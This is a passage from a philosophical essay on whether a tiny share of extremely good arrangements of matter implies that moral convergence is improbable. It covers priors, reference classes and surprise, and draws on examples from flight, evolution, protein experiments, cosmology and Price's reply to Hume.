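Many writers have replied that the question is badly posed until someone specifies which quantity is spread evenly. Van Fraassen answers that this reply abandons the principle, which was supposed to provide probabilities when that kind of information is missing.

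The physicist E. T. Jaynes and others hoped to save the principle by looking for probabilities that do not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the unit of measurement. For a quantity that is always positive, this means giving equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 1 to 2 cm and 2 to 4 cm. The method gives consistent answers for the cubes if the range excludes zero. If an edge is known to be between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is about 0.63, whether one starts from lengths or areas.

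However, the method fails for mixtures. Suppose a glass contains 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The method gives a probability of about 0.27 that at least half of the mixture is water when applied to the proportion of water, but 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Van Fraassen credits this result to Peter Milne and notes that Jaynes accepted that the principle remains ambiguous in this case.

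These examples involve continuous quantities, but the same problem arises when there are finitely many possibilities. Suppose the future contains 1,000 regions, people use each region either well or badly, and the future is extremely good if they use at least 900 of them well. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to distribute good and bad uses over the regions, and about one in 10<sup>161</sup> of them makes the future extremely good, so indifference among the distributions gives that probability. But one could instead be indifferent about the number of regions that people use well, which could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Then 101 of the 1,001 possibilities make the future extremely good, which gives a probability of about 10 per cent, 160 orders of magnitude higher.

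Physics gives a reason not to insist on the more detailed description, even though it leaves nothing out. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we keep track of which particle is which, there are four arrangements, and the probability that both are in the first state is one in four. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is one in three. Photons follow the second rule. Electrons follow a third, on which two of them can never share a state, so the probability is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles follow the first rule, and nobody could have worked out by pure thought which rule applies to which particles. So even for arrangements of matter, we have to discover the right way to count.

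### Equal weights and learning

Giving equal weight to every detailed possibility also makes it impossible to learn from experience. Schwarz imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. We should become fairly confident that the rest are black too. But suppose ravens can be black or white, and we initially give every distribution of colours the same probability. The 900 unseen ravens then have 2<sup>900</sup> equally probable distributions, so the probability that they are all black is only about one in 10<sup>271</sup>.

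Robert Smithson sets out the general problem in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time it runs. If every sequence of results is equally probable, the next result has an even chance of being A, however many As have come before. If every proportion of As is equally probable instead, the probability of another A after *i* As in a row is (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), which is 99 per cent after 98 As. These two assumptions correspond to the two ways of counting the 1,000 regions.

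This is a problem for the third premise's demand for extraordinary evidence. If the prior treats every complete history of the world's matter as equally probable, the past provides no evidence about the future. Observations of how people reason, or of what they do with power, could not raise the probability of an extremely good outcome later. They could not support any other forecast either, even that the Earth will exist next week. Anyone who thinks evidence could in principle overcome the base rate must therefore start from a different prior over histories, one that makes some patterns more probable than others.

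### Which class of cases to use

Defending the share as an ordinary base rate, like the frequency of a disease, avoids the principle of indifference but runs into the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome may differ between them. A sixty-year-old woman estimating her chance of living to eighty might be a smoker, a keen cyclist and the daughter of parents who both lived past ninety. Each fact puts her in a group with a different survival rate. The problem is most obvious for those who define probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts of probability.

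Our future belongs to the class of all arrangements of matter, and also to the much narrower class of likely futures. A forecaster normally uses the narrowest class that still contains enough cases for a reliable estimate. By that standard, the class of all arrangements is far too wide.

Narrower classes can be more relevant, but they have fewer observed cases. The long-run futures of technological civilisations would be a highly relevant class, but nobody has observed a completed one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. We therefore can't expect much help from these methods in predicting the future of our civilisation, which is an individual case.

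### Adding up over processes

A more promising approach is to start from what might produce the future. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests a partial remedy for the conflicting answers that the principle of indifference gives in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). As Smithson reports it, the remedy is to apply the principle at the most basic level of explanation, considering causes before their effects. Suppose someone draws a marble that might be red, blue or green, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference about the lamp gives a probability of one in two that it is on, while indifference about the marble gives one in three. The marble determines the state of the lamp, so the answer should be one in three.

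At first, this rule seems to help the base rate argument. In another of Huemer's examples, scientists put an artificial brain in one of 4 million possible states, 100,000 of which are painful. Since the brain's physical state determines how it feels, we should count physical states and give pain a probability of one in 40. If we divided the possibilities into pain, pleasure and neither, we would wrongly give pain a probability of one in three. By the same reasoning, we should count arrangements of matter before sorting them into good and bad.

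But arrangements of matter have causes too, so under the rule we should consider those causes first. The brain example also works only because it is artificial. Huemer stipulates this so that readers set aside what they know about the states brains are typically in. We have no such reason to set aside what we know about how futures come about.

The probability of an extremely good outcome is a sum over the processes that might shape the future:

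P(good outcome) = the sum, over all processes, of P(process) × P(good outcome, given that process)

This formula is a theorem of probability theory and does not rely on the principle of indifference. It requires only that the processes on the list cover every possibility and do not overlap.

Suppose there are two. The first, with a probability of 0.95, is drift. Nobody's aims have a lasting influence, and matter is no more likely to end up in one arrangement than another, so the chance of an extremely good outcome is 2<sup>-1000</sup>. The second, with a probability of 0.05, is successful moral reflection. People make a serious effort to work out what is good and have the power to act on their conclusions. They might still reach the wrong conclusions, so suppose this gives an extremely good outcome half the time. Then:

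P(good outcome) = 0.95 × 2<sup>-1000</sup> + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

Drift contributes about 9 × 10<sup>-302</sup> to this total. If only one in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> arrangements were extremely good, the total would still be 0.025. Value could be arbitrarily fragile without affecting the forecast.

The numbers are invented, but a sum of probabilities is never smaller than any of its terms. If successful reflection leads to an extremely good outcome half the time, the total probability of such an outcome can be as low as one in a billion only if the probability of successful reflection is at most two in a billion. For the total to be as low as one in 100 factorial, the probability of successful reflection would have to be at most two in 100 factorial.

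A steering process is any process, such as natural selection or deliberate design, that makes some outcomes far more likely than their share of the possibilities would suggest. We can therefore use the share of good outcomes to forecast how likely they are only if we are almost certain that no steering process favours them. Value fragility does not support that assumption, because it is a claim about how many arrangements are good, not about what produces them.

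A defender of the argument might reply that the share is only a starting point, set before we consider that people exist and have aims. But then the whole argument depends on the fourth premise, that we have no extraordinary evidence, and the tiny share doesn't support that premise.

### Running the argument again over goals

A better reply challenges the figure of 0.5. Reflection may steer the future very effectively, but it could steer towards vastly many goals, and we need a reason to expect it to steer towards the right one. *Should we expect moral convergence?* makes a similar point about our starting preferences. They depend a great deal on the fact that it was monkeys, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, that developed higher intelligence. The preferences of all these animals differ only slightly from one another compared with the whole range of possible preferences, so we would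 be very lucky if ours were close enough to the correct ones.

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a goal, only one goal is correct, and reflection is equally likely to end at any possible goal. The chance of a good outcome given reflection then falls from 0.5 to 2<sup>-1000</sup>, and the total chance of a good outcome falls with it. This version of the argument is much stronger than the original because it accepts that intelligent agents will deliberately arrange matter to suit their aims.

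However, the number of possible goals, like the number of possible futures, depends on how we describe them. Suppose a civilisation has to choose between 100 outcomes, and we treat a goal as a complete ranking of them from best to worst. There are 100 factorial rankings, so if each is equally likely, the correct one has a probability of one in 100 factorial, the benchmark in the notes. But a civilisation with full control over its future would bring about its top-ranked outcome, and the best outcome is at the top of one ranking in 100. With a realistic number of outcomes, this second probability would also be tiny. Still, almost all the improbability in the first calculation came from requiring the civilisation to correctly rank outcomes it would never choose.

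A uniform prior over rankings also gives nearly all its weight to goals with no pattern. One such goal might rank a world of happy people between two nearly identical clouds of gas. If we think goals with some recognisable point are more likely than patternless ones, we need a prior that favours simplicity.

### Simplicity priors

Schwarz describes a precise way to favour simplicity, developed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It treats each hypothesis as a program for a universal computer, one that can run any program, and gives it a prior of about 2<sup>-*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis. If a coin toss determined each bit of a program, the chance that the first *K* tosses would produce a particular program of *K* bits is 2<sup>-*K*</sup>.

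This prior makes learning possible again. The hypothesis that all ravens are black is simpler than the hypothesis that the first 100 we see are black and the rest white, so it starts with a higher probability. Indifference still applies in a limited form, because equally complex, fully specific hypotheses get the same prior.

The same idea assigns a prior of about 2<sup>-*K*</sup> to a goal that takes *K* bits to describe. The table shows the earlier example with 2<sup>-*K*</sup> in place of 0.5 and the probability of successful reflection still at 0.05.

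| Shortest description of the correct goal | Chance that reflection reaches it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 20,480 |
| 20 bits | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 21 million |
| 50 bits | about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | about 1 in 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 1,000 bits | about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup> | about 1 in 2 × 10<sup>302</sup> |

A uniform prior over all goals that fit into a million bits would give each a probability of about one in 10<sup>301,030</sup>, no matter how simple it was. A simplicity prior gives simple goals much higher probabilities, but it does little to make moral convergence more likely if the good is as complicated as Yudkowsky believes. The correct goal would be extremely improbable even if it took only 50 bits to specify, about six characters of plain text.

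The length of a description also depends on the language. Schwarz points out that any theory could be expressed by a single letter in a suitably contrived language. He thinks one language must be privileged, but he does not know how to define it. In a language with a word for pleasure, the goal of maximizing pleasure has a very short description. In a language that can refer only to particles and their positions, the description must also specify which arrangements of particles feel pleasure. Every extra bit halves the prior, so two people who agreed about what is good could still disagree by hundreds of orders of magnitude about how probable it is as a goal.

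If moral convergence is true, the correct goal can be described briefly as whatever many kinds of mind would agree is good after enough reflection, as long as those kinds of mind are easy to specify. "Social beings that evolved and learned to reflect on morality" might be enough to specify them. Writing out everything the goal requires could still take an enormous amount of text, and working it out from the short description could take an enormous amount of computation.

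Anyone who assumes that the good has no short description of this kind is therefore assuming that there is no such convergence, and cannot use the assumption as an independent argument against it. For the same reason, an optimist cannot argue for convergence by assuming that the good has such a description.

### What the rerun needs

Both priors describe goals chosen without reasoning, whereas reflection is a kind of reasoning. When two people multiply the same pair of ten-digit numbers, there are roughly 10<sup>20</sup> possible answers. If they are careful, they will both find the right one, because the method of calculation makes it far likelier than its share of the possibilities. To keep the chance of success near the share of correct goals, the rerun must assume that moral reflection has no comparable tendency to lead people towards the correct goal. *Should we expect moral convergence?*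 allows that if moral truth attracts rational agents as strongly as mathematical truth does, they might converge wherever they start.

The rerun also works only if our starting point is of little use. If human values contain all but ten bits of the correct goal and reflection preserves what they contain, reflection will reach that goal one time in 1,024 even if it settles the remaining bits at random. Whether human values contain that much of the answer depends partly on what makes preferences correct. If the correct preferences are the ones we would endorse after ideal reflection, our present values help determine what they are. If the correct preferences are independent of us, we would need luck or some tendency of reflection to correct our mistakes.

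Finally, the rerun works only if we are nearly certain of both points. Someone who is unsure how reflection works should add up the probabilities over the possibilities, as before. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that reflection leads to an arbitrary goal, with a 2<sup>-1000</sup> chance of its being the right one, and 10 per cent confident that reflection tends towards the correct goal and reaches it half the time. The probability of an extremely good outcome is then about 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0025. This is a tenth of the probability in the original example, but still far higher than one in 10<sup>301</sup>.

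The defender can go up another level and ask why reflection should tend towards the correct goal rather than one of the many others. Smithson finds a similar regress in Huemer's attempt to justify learning from experience. Huemer moves from the results of a process to the chances behind them, and then to the laws that determine whether those chances are stable. Smithson replies that we can divide up the possible laws in different ways too. For example, the chance of A might be stable forever, or it might be stable until now and zero from now on. Both hypotheses fit all past observations equally well. If they start with equal probability, the probability of another A after 98 in a row is about 49.5 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if we assume a stable chance.

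A sceptic about convergence can do the same at every level by listing enough ways for reflection to go wrong and giving each the same weight as the hypothesis that it goes right. An optimist can just as easily group those ways together and give the group a probability of one half. Counting possibilities does not show who is right. A defender of the rerun can justify an astronomically small probability only with a separate reason to be almost certain that reflection does not tend towards the good.

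## The reply that the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied elsewhere, leads to a plainly false conclusion. At least one of its premises must then be wrong, even if nobody can yet say which. To make this reply, a critic needs only a parallel case in which the premises hold just as well and the conclusion is harder to believe than they are. The critic can do this without a theory of where prior probabilities come from.

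*Should we expect moral convergence?* makes the reply with a thought experiment in which God tells us that the universe ended up optimised for the best thing. If the base rate argument is sound, we should have given this outcome a probability of less than one in 100 factorial, so the news should surprise us more than anything anyone has ever heard. The author thinks we would not be nearly so surprised.

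### Rare events and surprising events

Very improbable things happen all the time without surprising anyone. In a 1948 article, the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished rare events from surprising ones. A bridge player receives 13 cards from a pack of 52, and there are 635,013,559,600 possible hands. Each hand therefore has a probability of about one in 635 billion, yet players are rarely surprised by the one they get.

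Weaver's explanation was that an event is surprising only if its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the other possible outcomes. He proposed an index to measure this, which Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, give as:

surprise index = (*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *p*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>2</sup>) ÷ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

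Here *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of the one that happened. The sum of the squares of *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the average probability we should expect the actual outcome to have. The further the index rises above 1, the more surprising the event. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) explains that the index is exactly 1 when all outcomes are equally likely, so no outcome is surprising even if each is rare.

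By this measure, a hand of thirteen spades is no more surprising than any other, but people do find it more surprising. Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935) opens with a mock newspaper report of a player who died of a heart attack after picking one up. The index matches their reaction if we count only two outcomes, "thirteen spades" and "any other hand". The index for thirteen spades is then about 635 billion.

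The same is true of the universe. If we list every arrangement of matter separately and give each the same probability, the index is 1 for every arrangement, including the best. If we group the arrangements into "extremely good" and "everything else", and the first group has a probability of one in 100 factorial, the index for an extremely good universe is about 9 × 10<sup>157</sup>. Weaver's distinction therefore does not settle how surprised we should be by God's announcement. We also need a reason to group the outcomes one way rather than another.

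Paul Horwich suggested such a reason. On his account, an event is surprising only if it makes us doubt our assumptions about the circumstances. Baras (2019) illustrates this in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?* with two dice that look normal. One lands 1642346124 in ten rolls, and the other lands 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has a probability of one in 60,466,176, but only the second suggests that something is wrong with the die. Suppose that one die in 10,000 is loaded so that it always lands on five. Ten fives in a row would change the odds that a die is loaded from 1 to 9,999 to about 6,000 to 1. The mixed sequence would rule out this kind of loading, and it does not suggest any other trick.

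A hand of thirteen spades is surprising for the same reason, since somebody might have stacked the pack. A comment on *Another non anthropic paradox* similarly describes surprise as what happens when an assumption about the world becomes too improbable compared with an alternative.

*A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) argues that Horwich's account fails to capture important features of surprises, and Baras doubts whether anyone has adequately explained why some events seem to call for an explanation. He also separates this question from how surprised people feel. Winning a million dollars in a lottery would surprise almost anyone, but it would not give them a reason to suspect the draw was rigged.

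Still, the account helps with God's announcement. An extremely good universe would give us very strong reason to doubt that matter was arranged at random. Few of us assume that about the future anyway, because we expect people to arrange matter on purpose. Similarly, a bridge player who has watched a friend stack the deck knows that her hand is one of 635 billion possible hands, but she isn't surprised to get thirteen spades.

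### Does the thought experiment justify anything?

Our reaction to the announcement would depend on what we already believed about the future, just as the bridge player's calm depends on what she already believed about the pack. A lack of surprise can therefore show that someone gives an extremely good universe a probability far above one in 100 factorial, but not that they are right to do so.

Comparison with coin flips makes the measurement more precise. The chance that a fair coin will land heads 525 times in a row is about one in 100 factorial. Someone who would be more astonished by such a run, from a coin they knew to be fair, than by news of an extremely good universe must think the universe is more likely than the run. They can then imagine shorter runs until both would astonish them equally. If they stop at seven heads, they give the extremely good universe a probability of about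 one in 128, and if they stop at 30, about one in a billion. The method is much less reliable for long runs, since hardly anyone can feel the difference between 300 heads and 500.

A defender of the base rate argument can accept the measurement and reply that our lack of surprise is a mistake. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 10,000, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in 100. Many people would not be surprised to learn that a patient who tested positive has the disease, although the probability is only about 1 per cent, because they ignore the base rate. According to the defender, we would take God's news calmly for the same reason.

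Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, distinguish what causes surprise from what merits it, which supports the defender here. In one of their examples, a man walking home on his birthday has no reason to suspect a surprise party, but he daydreams about one until he expects it. When he opens the door, his friends are there. The party does not surprise him, but he was not entitled to expect it. People's hopes for the distant future may likewise lead them to expect things they have no reason to expect.

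They also argue that a fact merits surprise to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to the person who learns it. Nobody can predict the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, but the number surprises nobody because it does not matter. God's announcement concerns the fate of the whole universe, which is about as significant as a fact can be. So if the announcement would not amaze us, it must be because we do not consider such a fate wildly improbable.

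The thought experiment is therefore most useful for exposing an inconsistency. Someone who accepts all four premises but would be only mildly surprised by the news must either learn to be astonished by it or give up a premise. The second premise is the obvious one to give up, because it has little support except a rule that gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. That weakness justifies giving it up, and the mild surprise adds little to the case.

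God is also a poor choice of messenger. Hearing from God would tell us that God exists, and a powerful being who cares about goodness might have steered the universe towards it, which could explain part of our calm. A fairer version would use a perfectly reliable telescope that shows the distant future but cannot affect it. The news would probably be more surprising without God, but it is hard to believe it would be as surprising as 525 heads in a row.

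### Flight and a line from *Hamlet*

Some versions of the reply use real examples, so they do not depend on how anyone would feel. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes of a given size code for working wings, but natural selection has produced wings more than once. MacAskill and Moorhouse use these examples to warn readers of *No Easy Eutopia* against inferring that a mostly-great future is very improbable.

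They also compare humanity to the crew of a ship bound for a remote, uninhabited island. The chance of arriving depends on the crew's navigation as well as the island's size. A crew with good instruments can find a tiny island that a drifting ship would almost certainly miss.

The base rate argument is compatible with the existence of aeroplanes, because anyone who has seen one has extraordinary evidence that they exist, so the parallel has to be with a forecast made before there were any. Someone in 1800 might have wondered whether people would ever build a flying machine. If she started from the share of arrangements of metal that can fly, she would get a number too small to take seriously. But she would also know that birds fly, that many people want to, and that inventors learn from their failures. She could reasonably put the chance at one in ten without knowing anything about that share.

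Suppose the counting method would have put the probability of flight at one in 10<sup>100</sup>. The first aeroplane's takeoff then favours her method over counting by a ratio of 10<sup>99</sup> to one. Only someone with extraordinary prior confidence in counting could still trust it after that result.

However, people cite flight as an example because it succeeded. People also spent centuries looking for an elixir of immortality and a perpetual motion machine, and found neither. Successes like flight show that people can reach a minute target, but we cannot infer from them how often people reach the targets they aim at.

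The biologist Richard Dawkins showed how quickly a process can reach a very small target in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, where each character could be one of 26 letters or a space. There are 27<sup>28</sup> possible lines of that length, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>40</sup>. A computer that typed a billion random lines every second would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> years, on average, to type the right one.

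Dawkins's program used cumulative selection instead. It started with a random line and made many copies of it, with occasional errors. It then kept the copy that most resembled the target and repeated the process with that copy. In the runs Dawkins reported, the program took between 41 and 64 generations to reach the target.

The program is fast because it builds on partly correct guesses. In a simpler procedure, someone guesses all 28 characters at random, keeps the correct ones, and guesses the others again. This takes about 105 rounds on average, compared with about 10<sup>40</sup> if they learn nothing until all 28 characters are right at once.

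Dawkins warned that his program is misleading in that it compares each copy with a distant goal, whereas natural selection has no goal and favours whatever helps organisms to survive and reproduce at the time. Natural selection gave birds their wings and tapeworms their hooks. A steering process can reach a tiny target only if it favours that target, or favours steps that happen to lead there. The success of natural selection therefore does not support moral convergence over power convergence, in which competition steers civilisations with great precision towards something unrelated to the good.

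### How large is the target?

Sometimes the target is much larger than it looks. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and with 20 standard kinds, there are about 10<sup>104</sup> possible chains of 80. In 2001, the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak published an experiment to find out how many of these chains can do something useful. They made about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and attached each protein to the RNA that coded for it. They kept the proteins that stuck to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, used the attached RNA to make more of them, and repeated the selection.

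This produced four new proteins that bind ATP, apparently unrelated to one another or to any known protein from living things. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10<sup>11</sup> random sequences can bind ATP. If so, there are about 10<sup>93</sup> such sequences. Someone who mistook the chance of finding one particular ATP-binding protein for the chance of finding any such protein would underestimate the latter by about 93 orders of magnitude.

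Value fragility is a claim about all extremely good arrangements of matter taken together, so the base rate argument does not confuse these two chances. But nobody has measured what share of arrangements are extremely good, and the proteins show that guessing a share from the number of details one successful example has to get right can be misleading. However, binding ATP is a fairly modest task for a protein. The share that succeeds may be far smaller for more demanding tasks, and making an extremely good universe is a very demanding one.

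The experiment also shows that a small target is easy to hit with enough attempts. By Keefe and Szostak's estimate, about 60 of their random proteins would have bound ATP before any selection. Having many attempts helps less with moral convergence. If a trillion civilisations each had an independent chance of one in 10<sup>11</sup> of reaching the correct preferences, about ten would be expected to succeed, which is too few to count as convergence.

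### The beginning of the universe

The universe began in a kind of state that makes up a far smaller share of the possibilities than one in 100 factorial. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of matter look the same on a large scale. Gas that fills a room has higher entropy than gas packed into one corner, because there are far more ways to arrange it across the whole room. Entropy tends to increase, and it is still increasing, so the early universe must have had very little of it. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose estimated that states as special as this make up about one part in 10<sup>10<sup>123</sup></sup> of the states in which the universe could have begun. Written out in full, that number would have far more zeros than there are particles in the observable universe.

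Cosmologists nevertheless believe that the universe began with low entropy. No known process steered it into that state, so the case is unlike flight. Observation may seem to have overcome the tiny prior, since starlight, fossils and our own memories all point to such a past.

But if every possible state had the same prior probability, observation could not do this. Over an immense time, particles moving at random will occasionally form a brain with false memories of starlight and fossils. This is very improbable, but it is still far more probable than a low-entropy beginning for the whole universe, because a brain is so much smaller. Equal probabilities would therefore imply that our memories are almost certainly false, including our memories of the physics that led to Penrose's number. Anyone who trusts that physics has already rejected equal probabilities in this case.

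Some philosophers deny that such a number is a probability. Craig Callender argued in 2004 that the special initial state does not need an explanation, and that having to assume an "improbable" beginning is not always a serious mark against a theory. We have no evidence that anything picked the initial state at random, as a dealer picks a card from a shuffled pack. Without such a process, it is unclear why a small share of the possible states should mean a small chance.

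A defender of the base rate argument could reply that the same way of measuring shares works very well in physics, where it predicts that gas released in a corner will spread through the room. But the shares are a good guide there because the molecules' constant collisions mix up their arrangement. Nothing comparable is known to have mixed up the possible beginnings of the universe. The future of civilisation is somewhere in between, since some forces scatter matter at random while people keep putting it back in order.

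### Theories that fit the data

In science, too, endlessly many theories fit any finite set of observations, and most of them are false. If a theory's prior probability depended on the share of true theories among those that fit, we could never be confident in any of them.

This version of the reply is harder to defend, because philosophers disagree about whether successful theories are true. According to the no-miracles argument, they must be at least approximately true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (Boge, 2018) discusses Colin Howson's objection that this argument commits a base rate fallacy, because it overlooks the possibility that very few theories are true. Suppose that a true theory always passes a certain test and a false one passes one time in 1,000. If only one theory in a million is true, a theory that passes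 has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being true.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied that we can estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. If 5 per cent of the theories in some field pass the same test, false theories can account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that, so about 4.9 per cent of the theories must be true, and one that passes has a 98 per cent chance of being true. More generally, a successful theory is more likely true than false if theories in the field succeed more than about twice as often as false theories do.

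Boge doubts that this works, because false theories may succeed more often than Dawid and Hartmann assume. Nuclear physicists use several models that predict successfully but contradict one another. One model's predictions depend on strong interactions inside the nucleus, while another's depend on those interactions being negligible. If ten successful models all contradict one another, at most one of them is true, so their average probability of truth cannot exceed 10 per cent, however often models in the field succeed.

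A sceptic could therefore accept that most successful theories are false, though it is much harder to accept that they are about to stop working. But if we gave the same prior probability to every theory that fits past tides, we could learn no more from those tides than from the 100 black ravens, and we would have no reason to trust a tide table. We plainly do have reason to trust one, whether or not our theory of the tides is literally true.

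Dawid and Hartmann's method also illustrates a more useful kind of base rate. It starts from theories that scientists have proposed and tested, which are very different from a random sample of all conceivable theories. An equivalent base rate for moral convergence would count how many of the civilisations that reflected for a long time reached the correct preferences. Nobody has a record of such civilisations, and even with one, we would need a way to tell which had succeeded.

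### What the defender can still say

A defender can reply that most of these examples are supported by evidence or by a known steering process, such as engineering or natural selection. We can test whether a protein binds ATP, and we can see starlight that an orderly past explains. But nobody has watched a civilisation converge on the correct preferences, and every proposed process for getting it there is controversial.

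The examples also differ in how easily mistakes come to light. Dawkins's program was faster than random typing only because it could measure which copies were closer to the target. When an aeroplane crashes, its designers know that they have more work to do. A civilisation with the wrong preferences might never find out, because it would judge its success by those same preferences. Forethought's essay points out that past societies became less cruel and discriminatory partly because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens in factory farms cannot do any of this, and neither can the people who would have had happy lives if a society had chosen to create them.

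This is a serious reason to doubt moral convergence. But it makes the argument depend on whether some process steers civilisations towards the good, rather than on value fragility. The fact that we haven't yet identified such a process doesn't show that none exists. Before Darwin and Wallace, nobody knew what process had produced birds' wings, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that there wasn't one.

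The reply therefore defeats the second premise wherever a steering process might be at work, but it gives no reason to think one is at work here. Moral convergence could still be unlikely for ordinary reasons. MacAskill's estimates show how much doubt can remain. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Some arguments in Forethought's essay later persuaded him to raise this to nearly 10 per cent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Even then, he and Moorhouse thought the most likely route to a mostly-great future was for some people to aim at the good and trade or compromise with the rest.

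## How evidence overcomes a prior of one in 52 factorial

The other reply in *Should we expect moral convergence?* accepts the tiny prior and challenges the third premise, using the example of a shuffled pack of cards. The author admits that updating from extremely small priors is confusing, but thinks it is much less strange than it looks. Before the cards are dealt, each possible order has a probability of one in 52 factorial. Afterwards, we are perhaps 90 per cent sure of one exact order. The notes don't give the steps between these two figures.

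### From the shuffle to 90 per cent

A pack of 52 cards has 52 factorial (52!) possible orders, or about 8.07 × 10<sup>67</sup>. A thorough shuffle makes them all about equally likely, so a physical process justifies using the principle of indifference here. Let *S* be one particular order. Its prior odds are 1 to (52! − 1), which is 225.6 bits below even odds.

Someone watches the deal and writes down the order of the cards. Suppose that records like this are completely right 90 per cent of the time, which is about what we should expect from a person who misreads one card in 500. Suppose also that a wrong record is equally likely to show any of the other 52! − 1 orders. The record shows *S*. Then:

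P(record shows *S*, if *S* is the real order) = 0.9

P(record shows *S*, if it is not) = 0.1 ÷ (52! − 1)

likelihood ratio = 9 × (52! − 1) ≈ 7.3 × 10<sup>68</sup>

The likelihood ratio is 9 × (52! − 1), or about 229 bits of evidence. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to (52! − 1) gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, a probability of exactly 0.9.

The number of orders cancels out, so the answer is the same for a pack of any size. A pack of 100 different cards has 100 factorial orders, and a record that is right 90 per cent of the time would still justify 90 per cent confidence in the order it shows. A person who spends a few minutes writing down the order of the cards can therefore overcome a prior as small as the one in the base rate argument.

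We can check the result by counting. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so in 12,000 deals we should expect *S* about 100 times, and 90 of those deals will produce a correct record. The other 11,900 deals will produce 1,190 wrong records. Each wrong record has a one in 119 chance of showing *S*, so about ten of them will. In total, about 100 records will show *S*, and about 90 of them will be right.

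### Why the record is such strong evidence

Only about three of the 229 bits come from the record being right nine times as often as it is wrong. The rest come from the number of other orders a false record could have shown. If *S* is not the real order, a mistake is extremely unlikely to produce *S* in particular.

Even a very unreliable record is therefore strong evidence. Suppose the person is drunk and gets the order wrong nine times out of ten. The likelihood ratio is then (52! − 1) ÷ 9, or more than 222 bits of evidence. The record raises the probability of *S* from one in 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> to 10 per cent. We should not believe the record, but it supplies nearly all the evidence we would need to believe *S*.

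Real mistakes are not spread evenly over the possible orders. A careless person might swap two neighbouring cards, but would hardly ever write down an order that had nothing in common with the real one. Suppose that every wrong record swaps one pair of neighbours, and that each of the 51 pairs is equally likely. A false record can then show *S* only if the real order is one of the 51 that differ from *S* by a single such swap. The real order is very unlikely to be one of these, but if it is, a mistake has a one in 51 chance of producing *S*. The two effects cancel exactly, so the posterior for *S* is still 0.9. The remaining 10 per cent is now divided among the 51 near misses, at about 0.2 per cent each.

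So the calculation does not require errors to be completely random. It does require that they have no special tendency to produce *S*.

### Price's answer to Hume

Eighteenth-century philosophers argued about this kind of evidence in a dispute about miracles. In "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that testimony loses force as the event it reports becomes more unusual. He concluded that no testimony could establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. The natural way to apply this maxim to improbable events is to compare the chance that a witness is wrong with the chance of the event, and to believe the witness only if the first is smaller. On this rule, we should reject the record of the cards, because a 10 per cent chance of error is vastly greater than one in 52 factorial, and we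 should reject every other record of a shuffled pack for the same reason.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister who had prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication, argued in 1767 that very slight testimony often overcomes an "almost infinite" improbability, and that nobody finds this odd. He was replying to Hume's "Of Miracles" in the last of his *Four Dissertations*. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes the reply as a direct probabilistic challenge to Hume's essay. John Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*.

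One of his examples is a newspaper that is right two times out of three. It reports nine uncommon facts, such as a person reaching their hundredth year, lightning killing a man, or a woman giving birth to triplets. Under Hume's rule, we would reject all nine because each is rarer than an error in the newspaper, even though we should expect six of the reports to be true.

Price's lottery example involves far smaller probabilities because he considers the order in which the tickets come out. With 50,000 tickets, there are 50,000 factorial possible orders, a number with 213,237 digits, yet we readily accept an ordinary report of the order.

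He also explains why a small prior need not count against a report. We learned to trust testimony from cases where it was correct about things that had been very improbable beforehand. A newspaper's record of accuracy already includes improbable news, so we should not lower our trust in a report again because its news is improbable. This defence works only if we have seen how accurate the source is on reports of the same kind. We know how often people misread cards, but we have no such record for forecasts of the distant future.

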